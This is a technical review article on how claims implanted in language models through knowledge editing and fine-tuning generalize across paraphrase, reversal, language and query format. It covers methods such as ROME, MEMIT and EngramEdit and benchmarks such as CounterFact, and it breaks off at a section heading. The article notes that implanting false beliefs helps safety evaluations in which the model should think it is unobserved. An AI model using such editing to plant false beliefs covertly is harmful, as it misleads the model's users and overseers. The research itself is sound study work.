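# How far claims implanted in language models generalize across paraphrase, reversal, language and query format

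## What does it mean to implant a claim in a language model?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step produces whole sentences. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training runs the model over a large amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Although nobody enters facts one at a time, GPT models reliably continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) started with that example to ask where in the weights such a fact is stored.

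Implanting a claim means changing a model's weights so that it states, and ideally relies on, a chosen claim. The claim may be new, such as the result of a recent election, or plainly false. False claims suit research better, since a model that repeats one is unlikely to have learned it in its original training. They are also useful in safety evaluations where the model should believe that nobody is evaluating it, as Sutradhar and Roger (2026) mention in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*

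The two main ways to implant a claim are fine-tuning and knowledge editing. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts. Knowledge editing tries to change a chosen fact without affecting anything else. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by purpose: fine-tuning fits a model to a kind of task, while editing updates its facts with little data and compute. In practice the two overlap, because a model can be fine-tuned on a single sentence, and editing papers often do this for comparison. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is fine-tuning on many machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat the claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested it at length in *Believe It or Not*.

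Editing research usually writes a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. The fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital is written (Canada, capital, Ottawa), and an edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation. Each triple holds only one fact, so when Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant a story of several paragraphs with an editing method, they first had to split it into single-sentence claims and have another model rewrite each as a subject with an old and a new object.

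A triple also hides wording. It stands for every sentence that expresses the fact, whereas the person making the edit often supplies just one, the training phrasing. Take as a running example the false claim "The capital of Canada is Calgary". Someone who has just implanted it could try the model on any of these:

| Test item | Text given to the model | Answer that fits the claim | Usual answer before the edit |
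|---|---|---|---|
| Training phrasing | "The capital of Canada is" | Calgary | Ottawa |
| Paraphrase | "Canada has its capital in the city of" | Calgary | Ottawa |
| Reversal | "Calgary is the capital of" | Canada | no settled answer |
| German version | "Die Hauptstadt von Kanada ist" | Calgary | Ottawa |
| List entry | "- Capital of Canada:" | Calgary | Ottawa |
| Inference | "The capital of Canada lies in the province of" | Alberta | Ontario |

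A person who believed that Calgary was the capital, and who knew some German and a little geography, would answer all six consistently with that belief, but a model may do so for any combination of them.

### A layer treated as a memory

Locate-then-edit methods calculate a weight change directly instead of training the whole model. Meng and colleagues introduced the simplest of these, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and MEMIT and AlphaEdit later extended its mathematics.

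The models discussed here are transformers, each a stack of a few dozen layers. Every input token has a vector (a long list of numbers), and each layer adds another vector to it. Part of this addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from the MLP, a small two-step network that works on one token at a time. Its first step turns the token's vector into another vector k, and its second multiplies k by a weight matrix W to give the output v = Wk. One can read W as a lookup table that returns the value v for the key k.

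Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual prompts to find out which layers matter for recalling facts. They added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the internal state at one layer and one token, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points, and the MLPs near that layer contributed much more to the effect than attention did.

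ROME therefore writes into an MLP in the middle layers. For the Calgary edit, the procedure has three steps.

1. Find the key. Run the model on short texts that end in "Canada", read off k at that word in the chosen layer, and average over 50 random openings so that the key does not hang on one context.
2. Find the value. Search numerically for an output vector v that, when substituted at "Canada", makes the model continue "The capital of Canada is" with "Calgary". A second term in the search penalises any change in how the model completes "Canada is a", so that Canada remains a country.
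3. Change the matrix so that the old key returns the new value.

The third step has an exact formula:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. The formula solves a standard least-squares problem with one constraint. It disturbs the existing pairs of keys and values as little as possible while making W′k equal v exactly. "Rank one" means that the added matrix is a single column times a single row, so the edit can change the layer's output along only one direction, whatever the input.

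How far it pushes depends on the input. For any other key q, a little algebra gives

(W′ − W)q = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction equals 1 when q is the edited key, and it is close to 0 when q has little in common with it. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, use this fraction to measure how much of an edit made in one language carries over to another. The fraction also gives a rough first guess for the table above. The paraphrase and the list entry both contain "Canada", so they should produce keys similar to the edited one, though later layers still have to turn the changed output into the right word. The German version contains "Kanada", whose key may or may not be close to the edited one. "Calgary is the capital of" does not mention Canada, so the edit should have almost no effect on it. Meng and colleagues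 note that the associations in their method run in one direction, so changing both directions takes two edits.

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and handles many facts at once. AlphaEdit also confines the change to directions that existing keys hardly use, so that old outputs stay the same. All three methods rest on the key-value picture, which Verma and colleagues use only to describe what these methods write into a model. Recall of a fact takes several stages, and the layer that an editor changes need not be the layer where the fact was stored. A successful Calgary edit in a middle layer shows that a change there can produce the new answer, but the original answer, Ottawa, may have come from elsewhere in the model.

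### The standard tests

An edit should work on more than its own training sentence, but changing the model's unrelated answers is a worse failure than not generalizing. Researchers therefore score edits on several criteria, whose names vary from paper to paper.

Efficacy, or reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the training phrasing. The paraphrase score, also called generalization or generality, is the same share measured on reworded prompts. Locality, or specificity, is the share of prompts outside the scope of the edit on which the model still answers as it should. In the running example, "The capital of Australia is" should still lead to "Canberra". Without locality, a model that answered "Calgary" to every question about capitals would get a perfect score.

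Implanting a false claim about one subject can also change a model's answers about related subjects. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on one false statement at a time. The edits succeeded in 100% of cases, but the edited model kept the right answer on only 10.3% of prompts about neighbouring subjects. In another comparison, they gave GPT-2 XL the false claim that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. Two of the methods they tested, KE and MEND, which use an auxiliary network to predict the weight change, also made the model place the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine.

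Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) later argued in *Editing Large Language Models* that the usual paraphrases change only a few words and keep the subject's name, so a good paraphrase score is weak evidence that the model can use the new fact. To test this ability, which they called portability, they added three kinds of prompt. The first replaces the subject with an alias. The second asks for the fact in reverse, for relations where that makes sense, such as those that pair one subject with one object. The third requires a single step of inference. For example, if an edit moves Watts Humphrey's studies from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should then place his student years in Ann Arbor rather than Dublin. For this third kind, they kept only questions where the model already knew the second fact needed for the inference. The Calgary inference needs the same check, because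 a model that does not know that Calgary is in Alberta will fail it even if the edit succeeded.

The meaning of "portability" has since changed. *EAMET* (2025), a paper on making many edits at once, includes alias prompts, reasoning prompts and "logical generation" prompts about semantically related facts that the edit ought to change. Two portability scores may therefore average over different mixes of prompts, and readers can't tell from either average which kind of prompt failed. The four tests have no separate score for translation (the German version in the table) or changes of layout (the list entry).

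According to Cheng and colleagues, evaluation in the field centres on two datasets. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, to distinguish robust storage of a fact from mere repetition of the target words. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to implant, two paraphrases, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is still correct. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower outside Paris, for instance, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The other dataset, zsRE, is an older collection of questions and answers from a task called zero-shot relation extraction. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, each record pairs a fact with a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. The unrelated fact is a weak test of locality because damage tends to show up on closely related subjects.

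The two datasets also use different scoring rules. On zsRE, the new answer must be the model's top choice. On CounterFact, it only has to be more probable than the old one, so an edit can pass even when the model would write a word that is neither answer.

### Overriding a fact and adding one

Any capable model has seen Ottawa named as Canada's capital many times in training, so an edit that implants Calgary must override that association in every wording. If the trainer instead makes up a country, Velloria, and teaches the model that its capital is Osk, there is no earlier answer to override.

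Slocum and colleagues sort their false claims in roughly this way. At one end are claims about events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Nothing in that data contradicts these claims, and Sutradhar and Roger say of them that the model has "no prior to overcome". At the other end is the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which contradicts basic physics. In between are false accounts of minor recent events and technical falsehoods that sound plausible. Overriding is thus a matter of degree, because the training data contains far less text about a golfer's decision in 2022 than about Newton's law.

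The two kinds of claim can fail in different ways. An override can fail by reversion, where the model returns the answer it gave before the edit. In the Pierre Curie experiment, for example, a model edited with one kind of constrained fine-tuning continued "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" by describing work on vaccines, as the new claim would suggest. But when given "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who", it went back to the discovery of radium. Meng and colleagues picked these passages as illustrations, so they show that reversion happens but not how often.

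Supplying a new fact in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, does not always displace the old answer. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) observe that the old answer may still keep a high probability when it conflicts with the new one. Their method subtracts some of that probability before the model picks its first word.

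A model cannot revert on an added fact, because it had no earlier answer. If the Velloria model does not produce "Osk", it produces a guess, an evasion or an unrelated word. This is a blank failure, in which the model gives neither the implanted answer nor a stable older one. Overrides can also fail this way. In the table's reversal example, "Calgary is the capital of" had no settled answer before the edit, so a failure on it will usually look blank. If the model still completes "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", that would be a sign that the old fact survives.

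Claims about real events after the end of training are a slightly awkward case, because the model has no stored answer to replace but can still guess what is likely. Slocum and colleagues found that their unedited model often favored these false claims because they were plausible. On open questions about them, it declined to answer about half the time, giving the event's recency as the reason, and the fine-tuned model still declined in 20% of cases. An invented name like Osk removes most of that guesswork, since a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

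The difference between the two failures matters when we ask whether a model believes a claim. If the edited model gives "Calgary" for the training phrasing and "Ottawa" for the list entry, its answer to the same question depends on the layout. One could say that it still believes the answer is Ottawa and has learned to recite a sentence, that it holds two conflicting beliefs, or that it is in a state between believing and not believing, which some philosophers describe in people. When the Velloria model answers "Osk" to one wording and gives nothing useful for the other, there is no rival belief, and the remaining question is whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't retrieve it from that wording.

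Experiments with invented entities are therefore the cleaner way to study retrieval, but they cannot show whether an old belief survives an edit, as experiments that override known facts can. The drawback of overriding a known fact is that an "Ottawa" in the list entry is ambiguous. The new claim may not have generalized to that wording, or it may have generalized but influenced the answer less than the old one did.

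## Does an implanted claim survive rewording?

An implanted claim usually survives rewording in part. How much survives depends on the method and, more than one might expect, on what counts as a right answer.

Unedited models, the baseline for this question, often change their answers when a prompt is reworded. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, in which the patterns for each relation are paraphrases of one another. A consistent model should fill the blank in "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" with the same network. The paper tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. Although the models only had to choose from a list of candidate answers, the most consistent one, BERT-large,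 gave matching answers to just 61.1% of paraphrase pairs, and ALBERT-base to 49.8%. BERT-large named the right answer for 48.1% of facts when given one standard pattern, but it was right on every pattern for only 29.5%.

Models can also fail to reproduce facts from ordinary training when a query is reworded. Among facts that BERT-large could produce with at least one phrasing, its answers to two paraphrases agreed only 65.2% of the time. One failed paraphrase after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit was unusually shallow. BERT-large is a small, old model, and newer ones are probably more consistent.

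CounterFact, the main paraphrase test for edits, is an adaptation of ParaRel with added data from Wikidata, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). Meng and colleagues, who introduced ROME, reported that its edits generalized to paraphrases and stayed specific to the subject, while earlier methods achieved only one of the two. Later reruns of ROME and its successor MEMIT gave paraphrase scores from about 40% to 97%. Differences in model and dataset explain some of that range, and differences in the scoring rule explain much of the rest.

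### Three ways to score an answer

The most lenient criterion is CounterFact's, under which the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one.

A second criterion checks the answer token by token. The tester gives the model the question and checks whether the token it ranks first is correct. The tester then supplies the correct token, whatever the model chose, and checks the next one, a procedure called teacher forcing. The score is the share of tokens the model got right.

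The third criterion is the one a user would apply. The model writes its own answer, building each word on the words it has already written, and someone judges the result.

Suppose the false capital in the running example is Medicine Hat, another city in Alberta, and each of the name's two words is one token. Given the paraphrase "Canada has its capital in the city of", the edited model assigns these (invented) probabilities to the next word: Toronto 0.40, Medicine 0.20, Ottawa 0.15, and the rest spread thinly over other words. After "Medicine", "Hat" has a probability of 0.95.

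- Under the first criterion, the new answer has a probability of 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. Ottawa has 0.15, so the edit passes.
- Under teacher forcing, the model's first choice is "Toronto", which is wrong. The tester then supplies "Medicine", and the model correctly picks "Hat". It scores 50%.
- Left to itself, the model writes "Toronto" and fails.

The first criterion can therefore catch a reversion to Ottawa but not a different wrong answer such as "Toronto". Teacher forcing is also flawed, because it gives long names partial credit for knowledge unrelated to the edit. Once the tester has supplied "Medicine", almost any model will add "Hat", edited or not.

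### What realistic scoring does to the results

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these choices matter. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from three existing collections of questions, and used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. One edit teaches the model to answer "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola", and GPT-4's paraphrase of the question is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" They tested six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, with a fresh copy of the model for every edit. They scored each edit both with teacher forcing, as was usual in editing papers, and by letting the model write freely and having a second language model mark the answer, as is usual for question answering.

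The methods succeeded on about 96% of the trained questions under the usual editing score, but under the realistic score they averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in add-on modules, lower that average considerably, with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5%.

To find the cause, they changed the conditions step by step on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. All figures are for the trained question, not paraphrases.

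| Change in scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Task instruction placed before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model builds on its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| A judge model replaces token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last step causes the largest drop. Earlier tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever the model would have written next. One edited model named Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day, then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Such outputs are bad answers for a user, but a model that repeats "Röntgen" has hardly lost the claim. So part of the drop reflects damage to the model's writing,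 and 55.6% probably underestimates how often the new fact is available.

The QAEdit results directly show the effect of rewording itself under realistic scoring. Each cell gives the score on the trained question, then on its paraphrase.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% → 56.0% | 56.2% → 50.3% | 56.0% → 57.6% |
| ROME | 58.5% → 41.1% | 55.5% → 43.5% | 69.1% → 57.0% |
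| MEMIT | 55.2% → 45.0% | 56.3% → 48.5% | 64.9% → 56.6% |

Rewording the question lowers ROME's score by 12 to 17 points and MEMIT's by 8 to 10. Fine-tuning loses about 5 or 6 points on two models and nothing on the third. Switching from the usual score to the realistic one lowers ROME's result by 29 to 37 points on the trained question alone. Most of the collapse that Yang and colleagues report therefore comes from edits that were already weaker on their own training phrasing than the older scores suggested, rather than from a failure to generalize across wordings.

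On CounterFact, stricter scoring raises some results. ROME's paraphrase score on Llama-3-8b rises from 42.2% with teacher forcing to 49.1% with free generation, and MEMIT's rises from 51.6% to 55.7%. This is probably because a freely generated answer can reach the right name after a few other words, which the judge accepts but token matching does not.

A claim implanted with GRACE can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On Llama-3-8b, GRACE scored 99.8% with the trained question alone and teacher forcing, but 41.2% when a task instruction preceded the same question.

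The results above are for single edits. After 1,000 consecutive edits to the same model, the realistic score, again on the trained questions, averaged 9.3% across all methods and was 0.1% for ROME. Most of the implanted claims were therefore lost even without rewording.

### Facts that depend on the text before them

One explanation for why a claim stays tied to its wording comes from training models on whole passages. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on short texts that each contain several claims, then asked about each claim separately. In one text, the Polish activist Marek Edelman spends much of his working life in London. The text then mentions the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising, his later activism and his work as a cardiologist.

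The models recalled claims from the start of a text best. For claims near the end, one measure of word overlap with the right answer fell by up to 56.0%, and a measure of similarity in meaning fell by up to 38.3%. Both models showed this decline with three fine-tuning methods. Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model learns each sentence as a continuation of everything before it, so a question without the earlier text lacks part of the cue. They tested this by putting the preceding text back in front of the question, after checking that it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer then recovered almost completely, so the model had stored the claim but failed to retrieve it from the question alone.

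They also prove, for a very simplified transformer, that a single step of training can produce this effect. Suppose the model predicts the next word from a mixture of two earlier tokens, one that is relevant, such as the subject's name, and one that merely happened to be in the training text. Training ties the new answer to the mixture. If both tokens get equal weight and the learning rate is 0.8, their formulas give the new answer a score of 0.8 and the old answers a score of 0.5, so the model gives the new answer. Without the incidental token, the input only partly matches the trained mixture, and the new answer's score drops to about 0.57. The old answers depend on the relevant token alone, so their score rises to about 0.71 and the model goes back to them. The proof covers one update under conditions chosen to make the mechanism visible, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is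 in a full model.

Two obvious remedies failed to remove the decline in recall for later claims. Splitting the passage into separate sentences helped slightly with later claims but hurt the early ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the split broke links between sentences, because a sentence about "he" no longer identifies the person. Training on several rewritten versions of each passage did worse, lowering recall at every position without reducing the decline. The researchers guess that either the rewriting added noise or versions with the same meaning strengthened the model's dependence on context, but they tested neither explanation.

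Their own method, COIN, aims to reduce this dependence by adding a penalty whenever the model's prediction from the full preceding text differs from its prediction from only the last few tokens. COIN reduced the drop in word overlap between the first claims and the last from 41.8% to 22.9%, so much of the problem remains. The extra predictions also slow training.

The same experiments found an even starker contrast with UnKE and AnyEdit, two editing methods for long texts that attach a passage to one constructed question. Given that exact question, the edited model can reproduce the passage. But when asked about single claims in the passage, Llama3-8B scored 19.2 out of 100 for word overlap after UnKE and 19.7 after AnyEdit, compared with 17.6 before any edit. Plain fine-tuning on the passage reached 51.8, although all three methods would have passed a test that only checked recitation.

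### Paraphrases that miss the edit

In an ordinary transformer, it is hard to tell whether an edit failed on a paraphrase because it had no effect there or because its effect was too weak. This is easier to tell in some recent models, among them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which contain a large table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. At each token, the model looks up the sequences that end there and adds their vectors to its computation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) implants facts by changing only these vectors in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in the table.

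Here an edit depends almost mechanically on wording, because it changes only the vectors for specific token sequences. In "The capital of Canada is", the lookup at "Canada" finds the vectors for "of Canada", "capital of Canada" and "The capital of Canada", and the edit changes those three. The paraphrase "Canada has its capital in the city of" contains none of these sequences, so the edit has no effect on it. An edit is more likely to survive rewording if the name has two or more tokens, since at least one sequence then lies inside the name and appears in any sentence that uses it.

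EngramEdit therefore has the model write four rewordings of each fact before the edit, with different words in front of the subject, and calculates one set of changes that works for all of them. Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence and tested them on 4,000 paraphrases that the method had not used. The edits succeeded on 75.0% of the paraphrases without the extra rewordings, 95.2% with two rewordings per fact, and 97.0% with four. Using more than four added almost nothing. Success on the training phrasing stayed above 99% throughout.

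They then checked which of the changed vectors each paraphrase activated. Seventy-eight paraphrases (1.95%) activated none of the vectors changed for their fact, and these made up 50.36% of all failures. In the other half of this model's failures, the paraphrase activated part of the edit, but the old answer still scored higher. Editing with more varied rewordings can be expected to fix only the failures in which none of the changed vectors were activated.

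Another test confirms that the changed vectors carry the new fact. When Cai and colleagues switched off the vectors belonging to a fact (fewer than five on average), 5,228 of 5,850 previously successful prompts failed, and on average the model was again more likely to give the old answer than the new one. Switching off the same number of other changed vectors made no prompt fail. The old fact was still in the rest of the model, as expected, because the method leaves the rest unchanged.

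The 97.0% needs some caution because it uses the most lenient of the three criteria and comes from one model of an unusual design. It also doesn't mean that the model can use the facts freely. On questions that combine two facts, a model edited in the same way was right 9.5% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 36.9% when it reasoned step by step. Writing out the steps can produce the token sequences that trigger the edit.

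Rewordings also don't help every editing method. Cai and colleagues gave the same four rewordings to MoEEdit, which changes the model's MLP weights instead of the table. Its paraphrase score on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 59.8%, and its success on the training phrasing fell from 99.1% to 80.7%.

### When varied text makes a fact retrievable

The best-known evidence in favour of paraphrase comes from models that learned everything from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a small GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights on nothing but these biographies. Next they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it would learn what a question is, and asked the same kinds of question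 about the other half. (Moving from statements to questions also changes the request form, which is the next section's subject.)

With one biography per person, the model could predict the biographies almost perfectly, yet it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. Using a model five times as large didn't solve the problem, nor did making more than a thousand passes over the data. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences.

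Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier could not read the employer until the word just before it. That model seems to have learned something like "born on that date, studied there, therefore works at Meta", with no direct link from the person to the employer. In the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts before the text mentioned any of them.

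This closely resembles context reliance. In both experiments, a model learns a later fact as a continuation of earlier ones and fails to recall it when the question includes only the name. But varied text fixed the problem in one experiment and made recall worse in the other.

Part of the explanation may be whether the order of the facts varied as well as the wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li tested rewording and reordering separately, five rewordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41% accuracy, while five orderings of the same sentences gave 70%. The classifier results are stronger evidence. After five rewordings in a fixed order, the classifier could identify the employer at the first test point, before any of the facts, in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. With shuffling added, the figure was 99.9%. Rewording alone leaves the sequence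 of facts intact, and the model relies on that sequence. If the rewritten passages of Zhou and colleagues kept their claims in the original order, as paraphrases normally do, they left the main cue in place.

Allen-Zhu and Li also broke the dependence without shuffling, by replacing every "she" with the person's full name. The classifier's accuracy for the employer, again with five rewordings, was 98.1%. That fits the suspicion about pronouns in the experiment with split sentences. It also suggests splitting the passage, naming the subject in every sentence, and shuffling the sentences, a test that neither group ran on an already trained model.

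Other differences could also matter. The biography model started with no knowledge, so a new fact had no older answer to displace, whereas Llama3-8B already associated things with many of the names in its passages. The biography model was also trained to answer questions about 50,000 other people. This training can make up for a lack of variety. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed those questions into the training from the start, accuracy on questions about the other half of the people reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. When only some people had several biographies, the model also got better at questions about those who had one, so part of what it learned must have been a general way of storing facts with names. Editing a single passage into a finished model brings little of this benefit, because there are no other examples from which the model could learn that way of storing facts.

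Rewording helps in EngramEdit for a much simpler reason: the edit then reaches more of the right token sequences. The advice to "add paraphrases" therefore covers at least two treatments. One widens the set of wordings that trigger an edit, and the other teaches a model to connect a fact with its subject. Rewriting a passage sentence by sentence may do neither. These results do not settle how well synthetic document fine-tuning works, because its documents vary in genre, order and purpose as well as wording.

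## Why can a model answer in one query format and not in another?

Layout can matter even more than wording. A model fine-tuned on "The capital of Velloria is Osk" may complete that sentence correctly but give an unrelated word after the list entry "- Capital of Velloria:". It may have learned the fact too weakly to recall it without the training phrasing, or it may have learned the fact well but not how to retrieve it when prompted with a list entry. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with ordinary fine-tuning, because the model learns the fact and its layout from the same sentence.

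Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, used two stages of training to separate learning a fact from learning how to retrieve it. They call each way of asking for a fact a request form. Most of their experiments use Pythia-410M, a research model with 410 million weights, and invented pairs of countries and capitals.

In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). A second copy was trained on the same facts, written as statements and in four other forms: a label ("Capital of A: B."), an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, and a two-line dialogue. Both copies got the same amount of text. In the second stage, both received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements and scattered among sentences from Wikipedia. Each new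 fact appeared about eleven times.

Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts in eight request forms. An answer counted only if the model's own output began with the right capital, a much stricter rule than CounterFact's. The scores below are averages over eight training runs.

| Text before the answer | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (training phrasing) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
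| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both models had learned the new facts. They completed the training phrasing almost perfectly, and Jang and colleagues found no detectable difference between them in the probability of the right answer in that phrasing. Since the second stage was the same for both, the gap on the list entry must come from what the models were trained on before the new facts.

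More training on the facts did not close the gap. With four times as many updates, the statement-only model still scored 0.0% on the list entry, and its score on "The capital of X:" rose only from 2.4% to 4.5%. Weak learning is therefore a poor explanation for these failures.

The table also shows that the benefit of practice was narrow. Jang and colleagues count the list entry as a new form because neither stage contained it, but it is just the practised label "Capital of X:" with a dash in front. "The capital of X:" is nearly as close to the practised instruction. The two forms that share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any practised form, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved only to 16.5% and 22.7%. The five-form model therefore learned to retrieve a fact from requests that closely resemble the ones it had practised, not from any sensible request.

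### What the practice has to contain

The practice helped even when its answers were wrong or were not about capitals, so its benefit did not come from the facts it contained. In one variant, the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, written as a label. The model later retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals from the list entry and 72.4% from "The capital of X:". After practice on currencies, the scores were 90.0% and 98.7%. The lower scores after wrong answers do not show that wrong answers make worse practice, because the variants also differed in the amounts and forms of text.

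A little practice with the request forms during the second stage also helped. When Jang and colleagues wrote 50 of the 1,000 new facts in the five request forms and left the rest as statements, the model retrieved 38.1% of the other facts from the list entry. With 200 facts, it retrieved 74.4%. When they instead wrote 50 facts as ordinary paraphrased sentences, it retrieved 0.3%. Training on paraphrased sentences may therefore not help a model answer requests in other formats.

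The ending of the request mattered most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statement-only model's score from 0.0% to 94.8%. To test this more widely, Jang and colleagues chose sixteen request forms in advance and counted how many of the last tokens in "The capital of X is" each form repeated just before the answer. Accuracy averaged 2% for forms that repeated one token, 42% for two, 59% for three and 97% for four.

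A query's meaning predicted accuracy poorly by comparison. The model answered only 2.2% of queries correctly when they were worded "For X, the capital is", although this is plain English for exactly the trained fact. It answered 89.1% correctly with "The capital in X is", which is slightly odd English but keeps the country's name directly before "is". The word "capital" also mattered, since accuracy fell to 35.9% with "The seat of government of X is".

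Adding a passage of thirty unrelated tokens before each request left the successes and failures almost unchanged. This is consistent with context reliance, where a model needed the preceding text to recall a claim. Here, each training statement was surrounded by unrelated Wikipedia text, so the only regular cue the model could rely on was inside the statement itself.

### Swapping the state before the answer

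Because the last words matter so much, Jang and colleagues looked at the vector at the last token of the request, which they call the context state. This vector includes information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens, such as the name of the country, and the model uses it to compute the probabilities for the next word.

They tested its role by moving it from one request to another:

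1. Run the statement-only model on "The capital of X is", which works, and save the vector at "is" in an early layer.
2. Run the same model on "- Capital of X:", which fails, up to the same layer.
3. Replace the vector at the colon with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual.

For facts that the model could retrieve with the training phrasing, the swap at the best layer raised accuracy on the list entry from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap, which put the list entry's state into the statement, lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Neither swap changed the weights or the words of the request.

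A vector saved from a request about another country still restored the right capital in 95.1% of cases, and vectors from questions about currency and population did so in 94.6% and 92.8%. This suggests that the saved vector does not simply carry the answer, because a vector from another country's request would then bring in the wrong capital. The correct country's name is still in the request, so the later layers can presumably read it from there. In two controls, a random vector of the same length restored the right capital in 0.0% of cases, and so did replacing the vector at the country's name instead of the one before the answer.

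A more serious objection is that the experiment merely replaces a colon with "is". Before the first layer it does exactly that, because the vector at that point represents only the token. To see what later layers add, Jang and colleagues used the state from "The weather today is", which ends in the right word but names no country. In layer 4 this state restored 73.4% of answers, so most of the effect there comes from the final word. By layer 6 it restored only 1.8%, while states from requests that named a country still restored 70% to 78%, so the effect there depends on more than the word "is".

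Much of the difference between a working state and a failing one lies along a single direction. Jang and colleagues first took r, the average state for the statement minus the average state for the list entry. Then they computed a second difference, u, from two requests that have nothing to do with capitals: the state for "The value of X is" minus the state for "The value of X:". To repair a failing state h, they added a vector in the direction of u, scaled to the length of r:

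h′ = h + ‖r‖ · u / ‖u‖

A single vector, used for all countries, raised accuracy on the list entry from 0.0% to 92.1%, and on "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 98.3%. Vectors also worked across subjects. One computed in a model trained on birth years restored 91.0% of capitals, and one from the capitals model restored 96.9% of birth years.

Removing u from r and rescaling the result left a vector that restored only 1.0% of answers. Removing random directions with the same overlap with r instead left vectors that restored only 15.1% on average. The removal test is therefore less specific than the 1.0% alone suggests, and the successful addition is better evidence.

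The "context state" direction is only the difference between a prompt ending in "is" and one ending in a colon. In the failing model, facts learned before a full stop in a statement seem to be available only when the state resembles the one that "is" produces. The experiment still matters for implanted claims because it shows that a model can fail completely in one request form even when the fact is in its weights and a small change that doesn't depend on the fact is enough to retrieve it. This is a retrieval failure by the definition used here.

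### Changing the state only during training

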